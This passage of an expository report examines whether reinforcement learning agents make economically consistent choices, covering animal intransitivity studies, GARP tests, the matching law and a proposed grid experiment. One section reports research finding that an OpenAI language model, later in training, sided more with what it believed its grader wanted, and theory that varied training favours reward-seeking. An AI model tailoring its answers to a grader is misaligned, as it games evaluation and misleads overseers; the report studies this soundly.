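| Average of C and D | (3, 4.5) | (4.5, 3) | no |

Agent B responds to prices so strongly that its choices hide agent A's contradiction. Agents C and D each have a reasonable taste, C for the second good and D for the first, but their average purchases of each good are higher when that good is expensive.

An even split is ambiguous for a similar reason. When half the worms settle on each food, every worm may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one food and half the other. Averaging one agent's repeated choices can also hide inconsistency if the agent switches between two sets of preferences.

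### Animals that choose in circles

The biologist Sharoni Shafir reported in 1994 that some honeybees made intransitive choices between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much nectar they held. A bee can easily produce a cycle if it compares flowers one feature at a time. Suppose flower A holds 1 drop of nectar and is 1 cm deep, B holds 2 drops and is 2 cm deep, and C holds 3 drops and is 3 cm deep. A bee that takes the flower with more nectar unless the other is at least 2 cm shallower will pick B over A and C over B, but A over C.

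Thomas Waite described a similar pattern in gray jays in 2001. The birds had to go into a tube to fetch raisins. They preferred one raisin near the entrance over two further in, and those two over three even further in, but they did not prefer the one over the three.

Some other animals change their preference between two options when a third is added. Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly found in 2003 that adding a third artificial flower altered rufous hummingbirds' preference between the first two. Economists call an added option that has this effect a *decoy*. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found a decoy effect in 2011 in a slime mould, a single-celled organism without neurons. The slime mould, which avoids light, chose between foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit. Its choices between pairs of foods were transitive, but adding another option changed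 its preferences.

*C. elegans* sometimes makes intransitive choices between smells and tastes. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish with a different attractant on each side. They compared 28 options, including a neutral one, in all 378 possible pairs. More than 85% of the time, worms preferred whichever option attracted them more strongly on its own. Of the 243 sets of three substances that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% formed a full cycle. In one of these, worms reliably preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

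Since these were choices by groups, the cycle might have come from combining worms with different rankings. If a third of the worms rank three smells X, Y, Z from best to worst, a third Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, though every worm is consistent. To check this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the minority of worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole in a first trial. Most of them went to diacetyl in the second, so they did not have a stable preference for trimethylthiazole.

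The cause was interference between the smells. A moderate background of diacetyl made trimethylthiazole repel the worms instead of attracting them, while a background of trimethylthiazole did not affect their attraction to diacetyl. So trimethylthiazole acted as a different good when diacetyl was present. This result doesn't contradict the budget experiment, which always offered the same two foods and so could not have revealed a cycle among three. To detect such interference in a network, a tester needs at least three goods and should sometimes offer them in pairs.

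### When a contradiction is the right choice

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in 2007 that an animal may violate transitivity while maximising its fitness. Its best choice may depend on its energy reserves and on whether the same options will be available later. In 2014 McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston showed that an animal maximising its rate of food intake can show both preference cycles and decoy effects, because its current options are a clue to what it will find next.

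Suppose one prey item yields 4 units of energy and takes 10 seconds to eat, and another yields 7 units and takes 30 seconds. If the animal could earn 0.1 units a second elsewhere, it gives up 1 unit by eating the quick item and 3 by eating the slow one. The slow item is better, with a net gain of 4 units against 3. Now suppose the animal sees a third food, which it doesn't want but which tends to grow in rich patches. If it now expects to earn 0.2 units a second elsewhere, it gives up twice as much by eating either item, and the net gains fall to 2 for the quick item and 1 for the slow one. The animal should switch to the quick item, and an observer who recorded only its choices and the foods available would see a decoy effect.

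Experiments with starlings support part of this reply. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik pointed out in 2004 that animals have to learn about options by experiencing them, so adding a poor option can change how well fed the animals are. They found that a decoy affected the starlings' choices when the birds' energy reserves differed between conditions, but not when the reserves were the same.

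That doesn't show every reported cycle is adaptive. If a researcher may assume any hidden change of state after the fact, no list of choices can count as inconsistent. The explanation is testable only if the researcher measures or controls the state, as in the starling experiment.

Satiety can change an animal's preferences quickly. When the Cambridge researchers gave monkeys 100 to 175 ml of grape juice before testing, the animals would give up much less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice. In the later recording study, the team monitored the monkeys' choices for such shifts, stopped recording when one appeared, and discarded some trials for 163 of 694 neurons for this reason. When testing people, they delivered only one in five of the chosen milkshakes and capped the total at 200 ml.

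Katzen and colleagues avoided satiety by giving each worm one budget line and 12 minutes to feed, but they therefore could not test any individual worm for consistency. Experimenters with live animals have to choose between collecting many decisions from one animal, whose state changes between decisions, and collecting one decision from each of many animals. Testers can avoid this trade-off with a trained network by resetting it between choices. They must also keep any simulated hunger or battery level fixed, because a network that receives its reserve level as an input may have learned to choose differently when reserves are low.

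## Does reinforcement learning produce consistent choices?

Developers know exactly how their agents learn, unlike researchers who study worms or monkeys, so we can predict how consistent each kind of agent should be before testing it. A value-based agent with accurate value estimates should pass GARP, and the size of its estimation errors limits how badly it can violate GARP. A policy-gradient agent can pass while earning much less reward than it could.

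### One ranking for each budget

Without exploration, a value-based agent ranks the actions in each state by a single number, so its preferences within a state must be transitive. GARP, however, compares choices made under different budgets.

Because the agent observes the prices, each budget is a separate state with its own list of Q-values, and those lists can be inconsistent with each other. They are consistent if the agent has learned every value exactly and the reward depends only on the bundle it ends up with. The agent then maximises the same function under every budget and passes GARP, as long as more of each good brings more reward. Discounting can remove this guarantee if expensive goods take longer to collect, because the same bundle then has a lower discounted value when prices are high.

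Errors in the estimates can produce violations, but small errors produce only small violations. Suppose the reward is the total number of units, the budget is 11, and the prices are (1, 1.1) and then (1.1, 1). The best choices are (11, 0) and then (0, 11). An agent will buy (0, 10) and then (10, 0) if it overestimates the reward from spending the whole budget on the more expensive good by slightly more than half a unit, and underestimates the reward from every other bundle by the same amount. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 10, so the choices violate GARP, with a CCEI of 10/11, or about 0.91.

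No agent with errors that small could do much worse. If every estimate is within ε of the true reward, the chosen bundle falls short of the best one by at most 2ε. If doubling a bundle also doubles its reward, it follows that

$$\text{CCEI} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{V}$$

where *V* is the best reward available under the least generous budget. The agent that bought (2, 5) and (5, 2) got 7 units each time when it could have had 12. If its reward was the number of units, some of its estimates were wrong by at least 2.5.

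Errors that large are most likely on budgets the agent rarely saw in training. With a step size of 0.1, Q-learning closes 41% of the gap between an estimate and its target in five updates, and 99.5% in 50. Suppose all estimates start at 0, and under some rare budget the agent has tried a bundle worth 12 five times and a bundle worth 10 fifty times. Its estimates are then about 4.9 and 9.9, so it prefers the worse bundle. Under another budget, it may by chance have tried a different bundle more often. A neural network shares its weights between budgets, which may improve its estimates for rare budgets or spread an error from one budget to others.

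If the tester leaves exploration on, the type of exploration affects the scores. An ε-greedy agent that picks at random 10% of the time makes about five random choices over 50 budgets. If its value estimates are exact, the other 45 choices are consistent, so the Houtman-Maks index stays near 0.9 or above, although a single random choice may lower the CCEI a lot. Boltzmann exploration makes mostly small errors, so it should lower the Houtman-Maks index more than the CCEI.

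### Values learned relative to the alternatives

An agent may also learn how good an option is compared with the others offered alongside it, as people do. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people learn by trial and error about pairs of abstract symbols. In one pair, the better symbol had a 75% chance of paying €1 and the worse one had a 25% chance. Another pair had the same probabilities but paid only 10 cents. The researchers then offered the symbols in new combinations, without feedback.

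The better of the 10-cent symbols was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse of the €1 symbols was worth 25 cents. Yet people chose the first in 71% of the trials in which it appeared and the second in 41%, and they still preferred the first when choosing between the two. People also tended to prefer the better of two losing symbols, which cost them 2.5 cents on average, to the worse of two winning ones, which earned them 2.5 cents.

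One explanation is *range adaptation*, in which the learner rescales each reward *r* by the lowest and highest rewards available in that context:

$$\frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Range adaptation gives a prize of 10 and a prize of 1 the same value if the alternative in each case was 0. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 800 people learned about prizes of both sizes. A 25% chance of 10 is worth 2.5 on average, and a 75% chance of 1 is worth 0.75, but range adaptation values them at 0.25 and 0.75. When people chose between these two options, they picked the better one only 42% of the time.

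Molinaro and Collins favour a different explanation, that people get an extra internal reward for picking the best option available. Their model fitted the choices better overall. It also explains why good learning conditions can lead to worse choices later. People who saw what the rejected option would have paid could tell more easily whether they had picked the best option, and in the fitted model they gave more weight to having done so and less to the number of points.

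The effect seems to come from learning by experience, not from a dislike of risk. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task with 561 people in 11 countries. People chose correctly between the two options only 33% of the time when they had learned the values by trial and error, compared with about 60% when the experimenters told them the prizes and probabilities.

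These preferences cost people money, but they can still be consistent. A learner that stores one rescaled number for each option has a single ranking, though not by expected reward. Contradictions appear when the same payoff is stored with two different values. A prize of 50 gets a value of 0.5 if the alternatives were 14 and 86, but 1 if the only alternative was 14. A learner would choose an option with a stored value of 0.75 over the prize valued at 0.5 but not over the one valued at 1, and an observer who recorded only the payoffs would see a reversal.

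A developer who rescales rewards separately in each training environment builds the same formula into an artificial agent. A test using only the training menus would miss the problem, because rescaling all the rewards on one menu in the same way does not change which option has the highest reward. To detect it, the tester has to mix options from different menus.

### Why a policy-gradient agent may match instead of maximise

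Animals often divide their choices in proportion to the reward each option has brought them. Richard Herrnstein described this pattern, the *matching law*, in 1961. Under this law, an animal that has obtained three quarters of its food from one lever makes three quarters of its presses there. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved that a learner will end up matching if it tries to maximise reward but ignores how its past choices affect the reward each option now gives.

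Suppose an agent picks option *a* with probability $p_a$, which depends on a weight *w*, and that $R_a$ is the average reward when it picks that option. Its overall average reward is the sum of $p_a R_a$ over all options. At a maximum, a small change in *w* makes no difference to this sum:

$$\sum_a R_a \frac{\partial p_a}{\partial w} \;+\; \sum_a p_a \frac{\partial R_a}{\partial w} = 0$$

The first term covers the direct effect of choosing some options more often. The second covers the indirect effect, that a change in the agent's habits may change what each option pays. A learner that ignores the indirect effect stops when the first term alone is zero. With two options, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so the condition becomes

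$$(R_1 - R_2)\,\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial w} = 0$$

and the agent settles where $R_1 = R_2$. With more options, all those it still chooses must have equal average returns. If every choice brings the same reward on average, each option's share of the reward equals its share of the choices, which is the matching law.

Sakai and Fukai's example has two options. Option 1 always pays 1 if the agent's previous choice was option 2, and never pays if it was option 1. Option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.2 after option 1 and 0.4 after itself. If the agent has no memory and picks option 1 with probability *p*, the average returns are

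$$R_1 = 1 - p, \qquad R_2 = 0.4 - 0.2p$$

The two options return the same amount when *p*, the share of choices that go to option 1, is 0.75, and the agent then earns 0.25 per choice. It would earn the most, 0.45 per choice, with *p* at 0.25. The agent misses this maximum because option 1 returns more than option 2 whenever *p* is below 0.75, so the agent chooses option 1 more often, and each increase in *p* lowers the return on both options.

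In Sakai and Fukai's simulations, an actor-critic agent and a simpler policy-gradient agent both ended up matching, but Q-learning without memory did not. When its choices were made nearly deterministic, Q-learning settled on option 2 alone, which yields 0.4. That is more than matching yields, but only because of the numbers in this task.

Not all policy-gradient agents should match, however. REINFORCE credits each choice with the rewards that follow it, discounted by γ, so it counts some of the indirect effect. Applying it to this task, again without memory, gives a resting point of

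$$p = \frac{3-\gamma}{4(1+\gamma)}$$

With γ at 0, the agent picks option 1 with probability 0.75, the matching solution. With γ at 1, the probability is 0.25, the best a memoryless agent can do. With γ at 0.9, the agent picks option 1 about 28% of the time and earns 0.449. An actor-critic agent without memory doesn't benefit from a higher γ, because it estimates a choice's effect on later reward from the value of the next state, and it can't tell states apart.

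Giving the agent the right information removes the difference between matching and maximising. An agent that observes its last choice can alternate between the options and earn 0.6, more than any memoryless agent. Sakai and Fukai prove that matching and maximising coincide when the agent's state includes everything about the past that affects the next reward, although learning may still get stuck at a local optimum. They tested this on a task where the reward depended on the current choice and the previous two. The actor-critic agent that observed both previous choices reached the maximum, while agents that observed one or neither earned less than the best policy available to them would have.

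Matching and maximizing also coincide when past choices don't affect rewards. The matching law then requires equal returns only from options the agent still chooses, so an agent that always takes the best option satisfies it. If a budget test resets the environment after every choice, past choices can't affect later rewards, which removes this cause of poor performance.

### Consistent choices that earn too little

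Even without such after-effects, an agent can fall short of the maximum reward and still pass GARP. Suppose the reward is $x_1 + x_2$ and the agent divides its budget between the goods in proportion to the reward each brings per unit of money. At prices (1, 2), those rewards are 1 and 0.5, so with a budget of 12 the agent spends 8 on the first good and 4 on the second, which buys (8, 2). At prices (2, 1), it buys (2, 8). Its reward is 10 each time, but it could have earned 12 by buying only the cheaper good.

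These are the choices of the agent that favours the cheaper good. The spending rule behind them can never violate GARP, because at any prices it buys the bundle that maximises

$$U(x_1,x_2) = \left(\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}\right)^2$$

This function gives (8, 2) a utility of 18 and (12, 0) a utility of 12. An economist who saw only the choices would conclude that the agent likes variety, though its reward function does not reward variety.

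Sakai and Fukai call this kind of rule *probability matching* and warn against confusing it with the matching law, which would put all the money into the cheaper good here. The two are related, though. Kubanek (2024), in *Matching provides efficient decisions*, studied a chooser that first divides its effort equally, then resets each option's share of effort to that option's share of the total reward. In the budget example, an equal split buys (6, 3), which brings rewards of 6 and 3. The next split is therefore two to one, and the agent buys (8, 2). Repeating the adjustment moves the agent towards the maximum:

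| Adjustments | Bundle at prices (1, 2) | Reward | Satisfies GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 3) | 9 | yes |
| 1 | (8, 2) | 10 | yes |
| 2 | (9.6, 1.2) | 10.8 | yes |
| 3 | (10.67, 0.67) | 11.33 | yes |
| No limit | (12, 0) | 12 | yes |

After *k* adjustments, where *k* ≥ 1, the agent maximises the sum of the two quantities, each raised to the power *k*/(*k* + 1). So if a tester froze the agent after any number of adjustments, its CCEI would be 1, and the score would not indicate how much the agent had learned.

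Kubanek simulated 9,000 choice situations with two to ten options. A single adjustment earned 90% of the maximum reward on average, and did best when extra effort brought diminishing returns. His maximising algorithm had to evaluate the options at least 16 times to do as well. If a simple rule earns nearly the full reward, training has little left to correct, so a trained agent might well keep using such a rule.

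If an agent samples its actions, its test result also depends on how much of its budget it spends with each decision. Suppose one agent spends each of its 12 units of money separately, with a two-thirds chance of buying the cheaper good each time. Another spends its whole budget on one good, with a two-thirds chance of choosing the cheaper one. On average, both agents buy (8, 2) on one budget and (2, 8) on the other, and earn 10. The first agent violates GARP about once in 7,700 tests on these two budgets. The second violates it whenever it buys only the more expensive good both times, which happens once in nine tests, as often as the uniformly random chooser violates GARP.

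### A learner that chooses in circles

The choices of a learner with a very short memory can form a cycle even when it initially ranks its options sensibly. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (Perepelitsa, 2019) analyses a learner that gives each option a fixed starting strength equal to its average payoff. After each choice, the learner adds the latest payoff to the strength of the chosen option and forgets all earlier payoffs. It then chooses again by the Boltzmann rule. One option counts as preferred to another if the learner picks it more than half the time in the long run.

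Perepelitsa proves that these preferences can be intransitive. The following three options form a cycle when the temperature of the Boltzmann rule, which sets how random the choices are, is 10:

- *Sure:* pays 1 every time.
- *Even:* pays 40 or −40 with equal probability.
- *Skewed:* pays 130 with a probability of 20% and −20 otherwise, for an average of 10.

How often the learner picks an option depends on how likely it is to leave after choosing it:

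| Pair | Chance of leaving the first | Chance of leaving the second | Picked more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and Even | 45% | 50% | Sure (53%) |
| Even and Skewed | 52% | 58% | Even (53%) |
| Skewed and Sure | 60% | 69% | Skewed (53%) |

The payoffs of Even are so extreme that the learner nearly always stays after a win and leaves after a loss, whatever the alternative. But Sure pays so little that whether the learner leaves it depends mostly on the other option's starting strength, so it is much more likely to leave Sure for Skewed than for Even.

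The learner is partly rational, in that it never prefers an option with worse payoffs, where "worse" means that the other option is at least as likely to pay more than any given amount. Perepelitsa also shows that the cycles disappear as memory lengthens, because each option's strength then settles at a fixed number. A frozen agent whose memory the tester resets cannot cycle in this way, but an agent still learning with a large step size might.

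### Which preferences can a reward express?

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that every deterministic policy without memory maximises some reward, even if not the one its developer wrote. A reward of +1 for doing what the policy does in each state, and −1 for anything else, makes the policy optimal. Such a reward exists even for the agent that bought (2, 5) and (5, 2). GARP can reject that agent only because the test requires utility to depend on the bundle and not on the prices.

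Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to state every condition that goals must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that one condition is that we can describe goals as preferences between outcomes. These preferences must rank one of any two outcomes above the other or treat them as equally good, so no two outcomes can be incomparable. They must also allow enough of one good to make up for a loss of another, which rules out incommensurable goods.

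Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and still not fit a simple sum of rewards. Each step may also need a multiplier that scales everything that comes later. A sum is enough only if the preferences satisfy a further axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. They warn that methods for inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour may give poor results if additivity doesn't hold.

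GARP tests only whether a ranking exists. An agent that puts safety before any amount of speed would pass, because a utility function with a very large weight on safety fits any finite list of its choices. A pass therefore doesn't show that the agent maximises expected total reward, which is what a reinforcement learning researcher might take "maximises a utility function" to mean.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, challenge the idea that reward maximisation is enough to explain intelligent behaviour. They consider agents that cannot observe something that affects what happens next. Such an agent can often help itself by arranging its surroundings, for example by writing a note. Since the note brings no immediate reward, and standard methods treat the missing information as noise, the agent may learn to write it only by luck. The paper proposes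 a second principle, "coherence", by which it means a good fit between agent and environment rather than consistent preferences.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and has no experiments. It identifies a real difficulty, which the actor-critic agent in Sakai and Fukai's task also faces. But in that task, a note of the last choice would raise the best possible reward from 0.45 to 0.6, so the agent already has a reward-based reason to write one. This suggests a problem with how agents learn, and not necessarily with reward as the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that such behaviour should eventually increase reward, but deny that this explains what drives it.

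### Does varied training make agents more consistent?

Training rewards good outcomes rather than consistency itself, so consistency should spread only if contradictory choices reduce the agent's reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of selection with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's frequency to its covariance with success. In a simulation, the researchers gave some actions an arbitrary label and varied how strongly it correlated with high reward. Labels became more common when they correlated with high reward and rarer when they correlated with low reward, and the equation closely tracked both changes. A label that no action carried could not spread.

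An agent trained at a single set of prices cannot make contradictory choices during training, so training cannot select against them. When prices vary, a single way of valuing bundles earns reward under every price list, unlike a habit suited to only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework for such selection pressures. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in a toy model from the forum post *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training causes reward-seeking to become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

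The evidence on whether real models learn to seek reward is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of an OpenAI language model from later in training sided more with whatever they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither experiment measured consistency. An agent that seeks reward everywhere should be consistent wherever the reward is, but whether varied prices produce such an agent has not been tested.

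### Predictions for each kind of agent

These predictions assume that the reward depends only on the final bundle, that more of each good is better, and that the weights are frozen unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Agent | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Value-based, exact values, no exploration | Passes GARP and earns the maximum |
| Value-based with a neural network | Violations mostly between bundles of similar reward, and larger ones on budgets that were rare in training |
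| Value-based with ε-greedy exploration | Few violations, some of them large, so a low CCEI but a high Houtman-Maks index |
| Value-based with Boltzmann exploration | Many violations, nearly all small |
| Policy-gradient, stopped early, sampling many small purchases | Nearly consistent, but earns less than the maximum |
| Policy-gradient, stopped early, sampling one large purchase | Frequent violations, though its average choices may be consistent |
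| Actor-critic, with after-effects it cannot observe | Equal average returns on every option it uses, and a higher reward if retrained with its past choices as an input |
| Either family, with rewards rescaled separately for each menu | Consistent on training menus, but prefers the best of a poor menu to the worst of a rich one |
| Still learning, with a memory of one payoff | Possible cycles, which disappear as memory lengthens |

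For policy-gradient agents, the tester can also take the most probable action instead of sampling. The agent that spends its whole budget on one good, choosing the cheaper one with probability two-thirds, would then buy (12, 0) and (0, 12), pass GARP and earn the maximum reward. If the difference in CCEI between the two families of algorithms is mostly noise, it should nearly disappear under this rule once both have trained for long enough on the same varied budgets. If a large difference remains, the algorithms generalise differently to new prices, which none of these derivations predicts.

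## How could a budget test be run on a reinforcement learning agent?

A literature search in December 2026 found no published GARP test of a deep reinforcement learning policy, meaning one computed by a neural network. Economists have run budget tests on language models, whose training usually includes some reinforcement learning, but not on an agent that learned to act in an environment from reward alone.

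In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) present what they believe is the first mathematical framework for measuring these agents' rationality. They score each action by how much less it is worth than the best available action, which doesn't measure consistency. In the column of cells with γ at 0.9, for example, an agent that leaves by the top makes perfectly consistent choices but loses 0.171 on its first move and 0.81 on its second. Their framework also separates an agent's performance in training from its performance after deployment, and a budget test needs to do the same.

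### Radars, image classifiers and simulated shoppers

The closest precedents come from radar engineering. A "cognitive" radar adapts its signal or its aim to whatever it is tracking. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, asked how a drone operator could tell whether such a radar, when tracking the operator's drones, maximises a utility function. In one version, the radar divides its time among several drones, and the share of time each drone receives is the quantity of a good. The price of a drone is how precisely the radar already expects to know its position. The operator can change that price by making the drone fly more or less erratically, and can then check whether the prices and quantities satisfy Afriat's inequalities.

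Their first numerical example uses 50 random price lists and a simulated radar that maximises the product of two quantities. This radar spends half its budget on each good, as the one-line program does, so it was bound to pass. The example shows how to recover a utility function from a radar that has one, but it isn't evidence about what a trained system would do.

In *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) tested 200 trained image classifiers of five designs. They checked whether each network's pattern of right and wrong labels could maximize some utility function minus a cost for extracting accurate information from the images. All the groups of networks passed comfortably. A second paper by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) proves that the condition on information costs in this kind of test is a special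 case of GARP.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because each network has its own utility function and the group shares only the cost. A single network tested alone passes automatically. With ten image categories, the model has 101 free numbers per network, but the data on how often a network gives each label to each category contain only 90. The networks also passed a stricter test with one utility function for the whole group, but by a margin about 20 times smaller.

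The recovered preferences also look unstable. For one design, the simplest utility function that fitted the data valued correct labels for trucks at 171 and for ships at 1.4. When the researchers trained the same design with a different schedule of step sizes, the values were 12 for trucks and 146 for ships. The data probably don't determine these numbers well, though the schedule may have reversed what the networks were good at. The fitted model did predict the accuracy of networks trained on noisier images to within 5.9 percentage points, which is better evidence that it reflects something real about the networks.

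Agents in simulated economies are closer to shoppers. In *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained 100 consumers, ten firms and a government together. The consumers decide how much to work and what to buy at prices the firms set. To check the result, the researchers trained individual agents further to see how much more reward each could get, and confirmed that consumption tended to fall as prices rose. As with the rats, that correlation is compatible with many GARP violations. A tester could freeze everything and set the prices by hand, but would have to count hours of work as a good, since a consumer's budget depends on them.

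*Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (2015) pairs a reinforcement learning algorithm with an Afriat-type test, but neither uses a deep network.

### A proposed experiment

Nobody seems to have tried the experiment proposed here. An agent starts each episode in the middle of a small grid with a dispenser on either side. Each dispenser gives out a different resource, one unit at a time, and collecting a unit uses up some of the agent's energy. The energy used per unit is the resource's price, and the energy the agent starts with is its budget. With a budget of 12 and prices of 1 and 2, the agent might collect eight units of the first resource and two of the second.

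Some details matter more than they appear to:

- The network's input should include both prices, the energy left and the units collected so far. An agent that can't see its own basket can't aim for a particular bundle.
- Walking should be free, every episode should last equally long, and the reward should arrive at the end. Discounting then treats all bundles alike.
- The dispensers should swap sides at random. Otherwise, a habit of turning left would look like a taste for the resource on the left.
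- Prices should be fractions such as 1.37, so that exact ties in cost are rare.

Prices could be set in steps instead of energy. But walking to a dispenser takes the same number of steps whether the agent collects one unit or ten, so the first unit takes more steps than each later one.

Comparing menus solves both this problem and the one caused by whole units. At prices (1, 2) and a budget of 12, the agent can afford 49 bundles, but only seven of them leave it without enough energy for another unit. The tester lists those seven and applies the menu version of GARP that Harbaugh and colleagues used with crisps and juice. This test is valid only if every extra unit is worth something to the agent, an assumption that *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) also makes for its tests of language models with a limited set of options.

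The reward function affects how sensitive the test is. Suppose the reward is the total number of units, $x_1 + x_2$. A well-trained agent then buys only the cheaper resource, which puts it at a corner of every budget. On the two budgets of 12, at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), the agent commits a violation only if it buys fewer than four units of the cheaper resource on one budget and no more than four on the other. At the corner it buys 12 units on each, so only large errors would produce a violation.

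| Reward | Best bundles | Units of the cheaper resource above the crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (12, 0), (0, 12) | 8 |
| $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$ | (8, 2), (2, 8) | 4 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | (6, 3), (3, 6) | 2 |
| The smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (4, 4), (4, 4) | 0 |

The last reward makes the test most sensitive, but here the choices that maximize it are the same as those of a network that ignores prices. The product has a similar drawback, since the best agent always spends half its budget on each resource, so shuffling its spending shares changes nothing. The sum of square roots is a reasonable compromise because the best division of the budget differs at every price ratio, and an agent that has found only one dispenser still earns some reward.

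After training, the tester freezes the weights and runs the agent on about 50 budgets that cross away from their endpoints, resetting its memory before each episode. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe an algorithm that improves the prices automatically. It nudges all the prices at random, estimates how often a chooser that isn't maximising anything would still pass, and moves the prices in whichever direction lowers that rate. The tester should do this with practice agents and then keep the prices fixed, because CCEI scores are comparable only between agents that faced the same budgets.

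### Budgets the agent has never seen

If the tester uses the budgets from training, the result mostly measures how well training went. An agent that learned to get the maximum reward on all those budgets must pass GARP, and so must a lookup table that stores the best bundle for each price list.

Budgets held out of training are more informative. The agent was never rewarded for its choices on these budgets, so any consistency must come from how the network generalises. The tester should hold out whole price ratios. If the agent was trained on prices (1, 2) with a budget of 12, then prices (2, 4) with a budget of 24 would not be a new test of its preferences, because the options are exactly the same. The second budget is still a useful check of whether the agent responds correctly to prices, since it should choose the same bundle both times.

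A tester can also use GARP to predict choices on new budgets. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) defines the predicted response as the set of all bundles that would keep the whole list of choices consistent. Suppose an agent chose (8, 2) and (2, 8) on the two training budgets, and the tester now offers prices (1, 1) and a budget of 10, which is exactly what each earlier bundle costs at the new prices. The agent can't consistently take more than eight units of the first resource. For example, (9, 1) would have cost only 11 at prices (1, 2), when the agent spent 12 on (8, 2), so choosing (9, 1) over (8, 2) now would contradict that earlier choice. By the same argument, it can't take fewer than two units. The prediction is therefore anything from (2, 8) to (8, 2), which a random choice would satisfy 60% of the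 time. With dozens of training budgets, the range is usually much narrower.

The tester should test the held-out choices against GARP alone, and then test the held-out and training choices together. An agent might pass on each set separately but fail on the combined set if it values the resources one way at familiar prices and another way at new ones.

An agent that uses a crude form of memorisation can still pass a test on held-out budgets. It could memorise the best spending shares for its training budgets and, at new prices, copy the shares from the training budget with the most similar price ratio. With the square-root reward, the share spent on a resource rises as it becomes relatively cheaper. Katzen and colleagues' proof about worms then applies, and the agent passes any consistency test with two resources. If it has memorised only the two training budgets, it spends two thirds of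 its energy on the cheaper resource at prices (1, 1.1) and collects 8 units of it, while the best bundle has about 6.3. It still gets 99% of the maximum reward, so the tester has to compare its bundles with the best ones to detect the memorisation.

This agent can fail the test if the reward makes the resources complements. Suppose the best policy spends 60% on the more expensive resource at both training price ratios, and the agent copies that share at prices (4, 5) and (5, 4) with a budget of 60. If the resources were divisible, it would take (6, 7.2) and then (7.2, 6). Each time it would spend 60 when the other bundle cost only 58.8, so it fails GARP, though with a CCEI of 0.98. Adding a third resource is probably a better remedy, because the proof about rising shares covers only two resources.

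Held-out budgets would matter more if developers trained for consistency. Andrews proposes penalising AI systems during training by the amount their CCEI falls short of 1. A high score on the budgets used for the penalty would then show only that the penalty had worked.

### Inability or preference?

An agent that brings back (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) may prefer that bundle, or it may be bad at using the first dispenser or unable to read the prices. An experimenter can't distinguish these explanations with GARP alone, but can do so by running extra episodes.

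The simplest way to check what the agent is able to collect is to close one dispenser. If the agent collects 12 units from the first dispenser when the second is shut, it could also have done so when both were open. Kurtz-David and colleagues did something similar by asking people to move a pointer to a marked spot. The tester can also start the agent with part of a bundle already in its basket, to see whether it can complete bundles it never chooses on its own.

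The tester can find out whether the agent reads the displayed prices by displaying false ones. If the display shows a low price for the first resource when the real price is high, an agent that relies on the display will walk to the first dispenser. An agent that ignores the display may still adjust after its first purchase, when it sees how much energy it has lost. This agent responds to prices, but only after spending part of its budget, so its early purchases may look inconsistent.

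Unspent energy is also a warning sign. If the agent often stops with enough left for another unit, either it can't use the energy or it doesn't want more units. In the second case, the menu comparisons are invalid. The tester can check whether the agent wants more by offering a choice between two single purchases, one containing everything in the other plus an extra unit. If the agent reliably takes the larger purchase, it probably does want more.

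These checks work best if training included some episodes with a closed dispenser or a partly filled basket. Otherwise the agent may fail because the situation is unfamiliar.

### Agents that sometimes choose at random

Violations can be surprisingly rare in an agent that makes frequent mistakes. Suppose an agent maximises $x_1 + x_2$ but on 10% of budgets picks a random point on the budget line instead. It faces a budget of 12 at prices (1, 2) and then at (2, 1). Its deliberate choices are (12, 0) and (0, 12), and each would have cost 24 at the other prices, so neither can be part of a violation. Both choices must therefore be random, and both must fall in the third of the line that was cheaper at the other prices:

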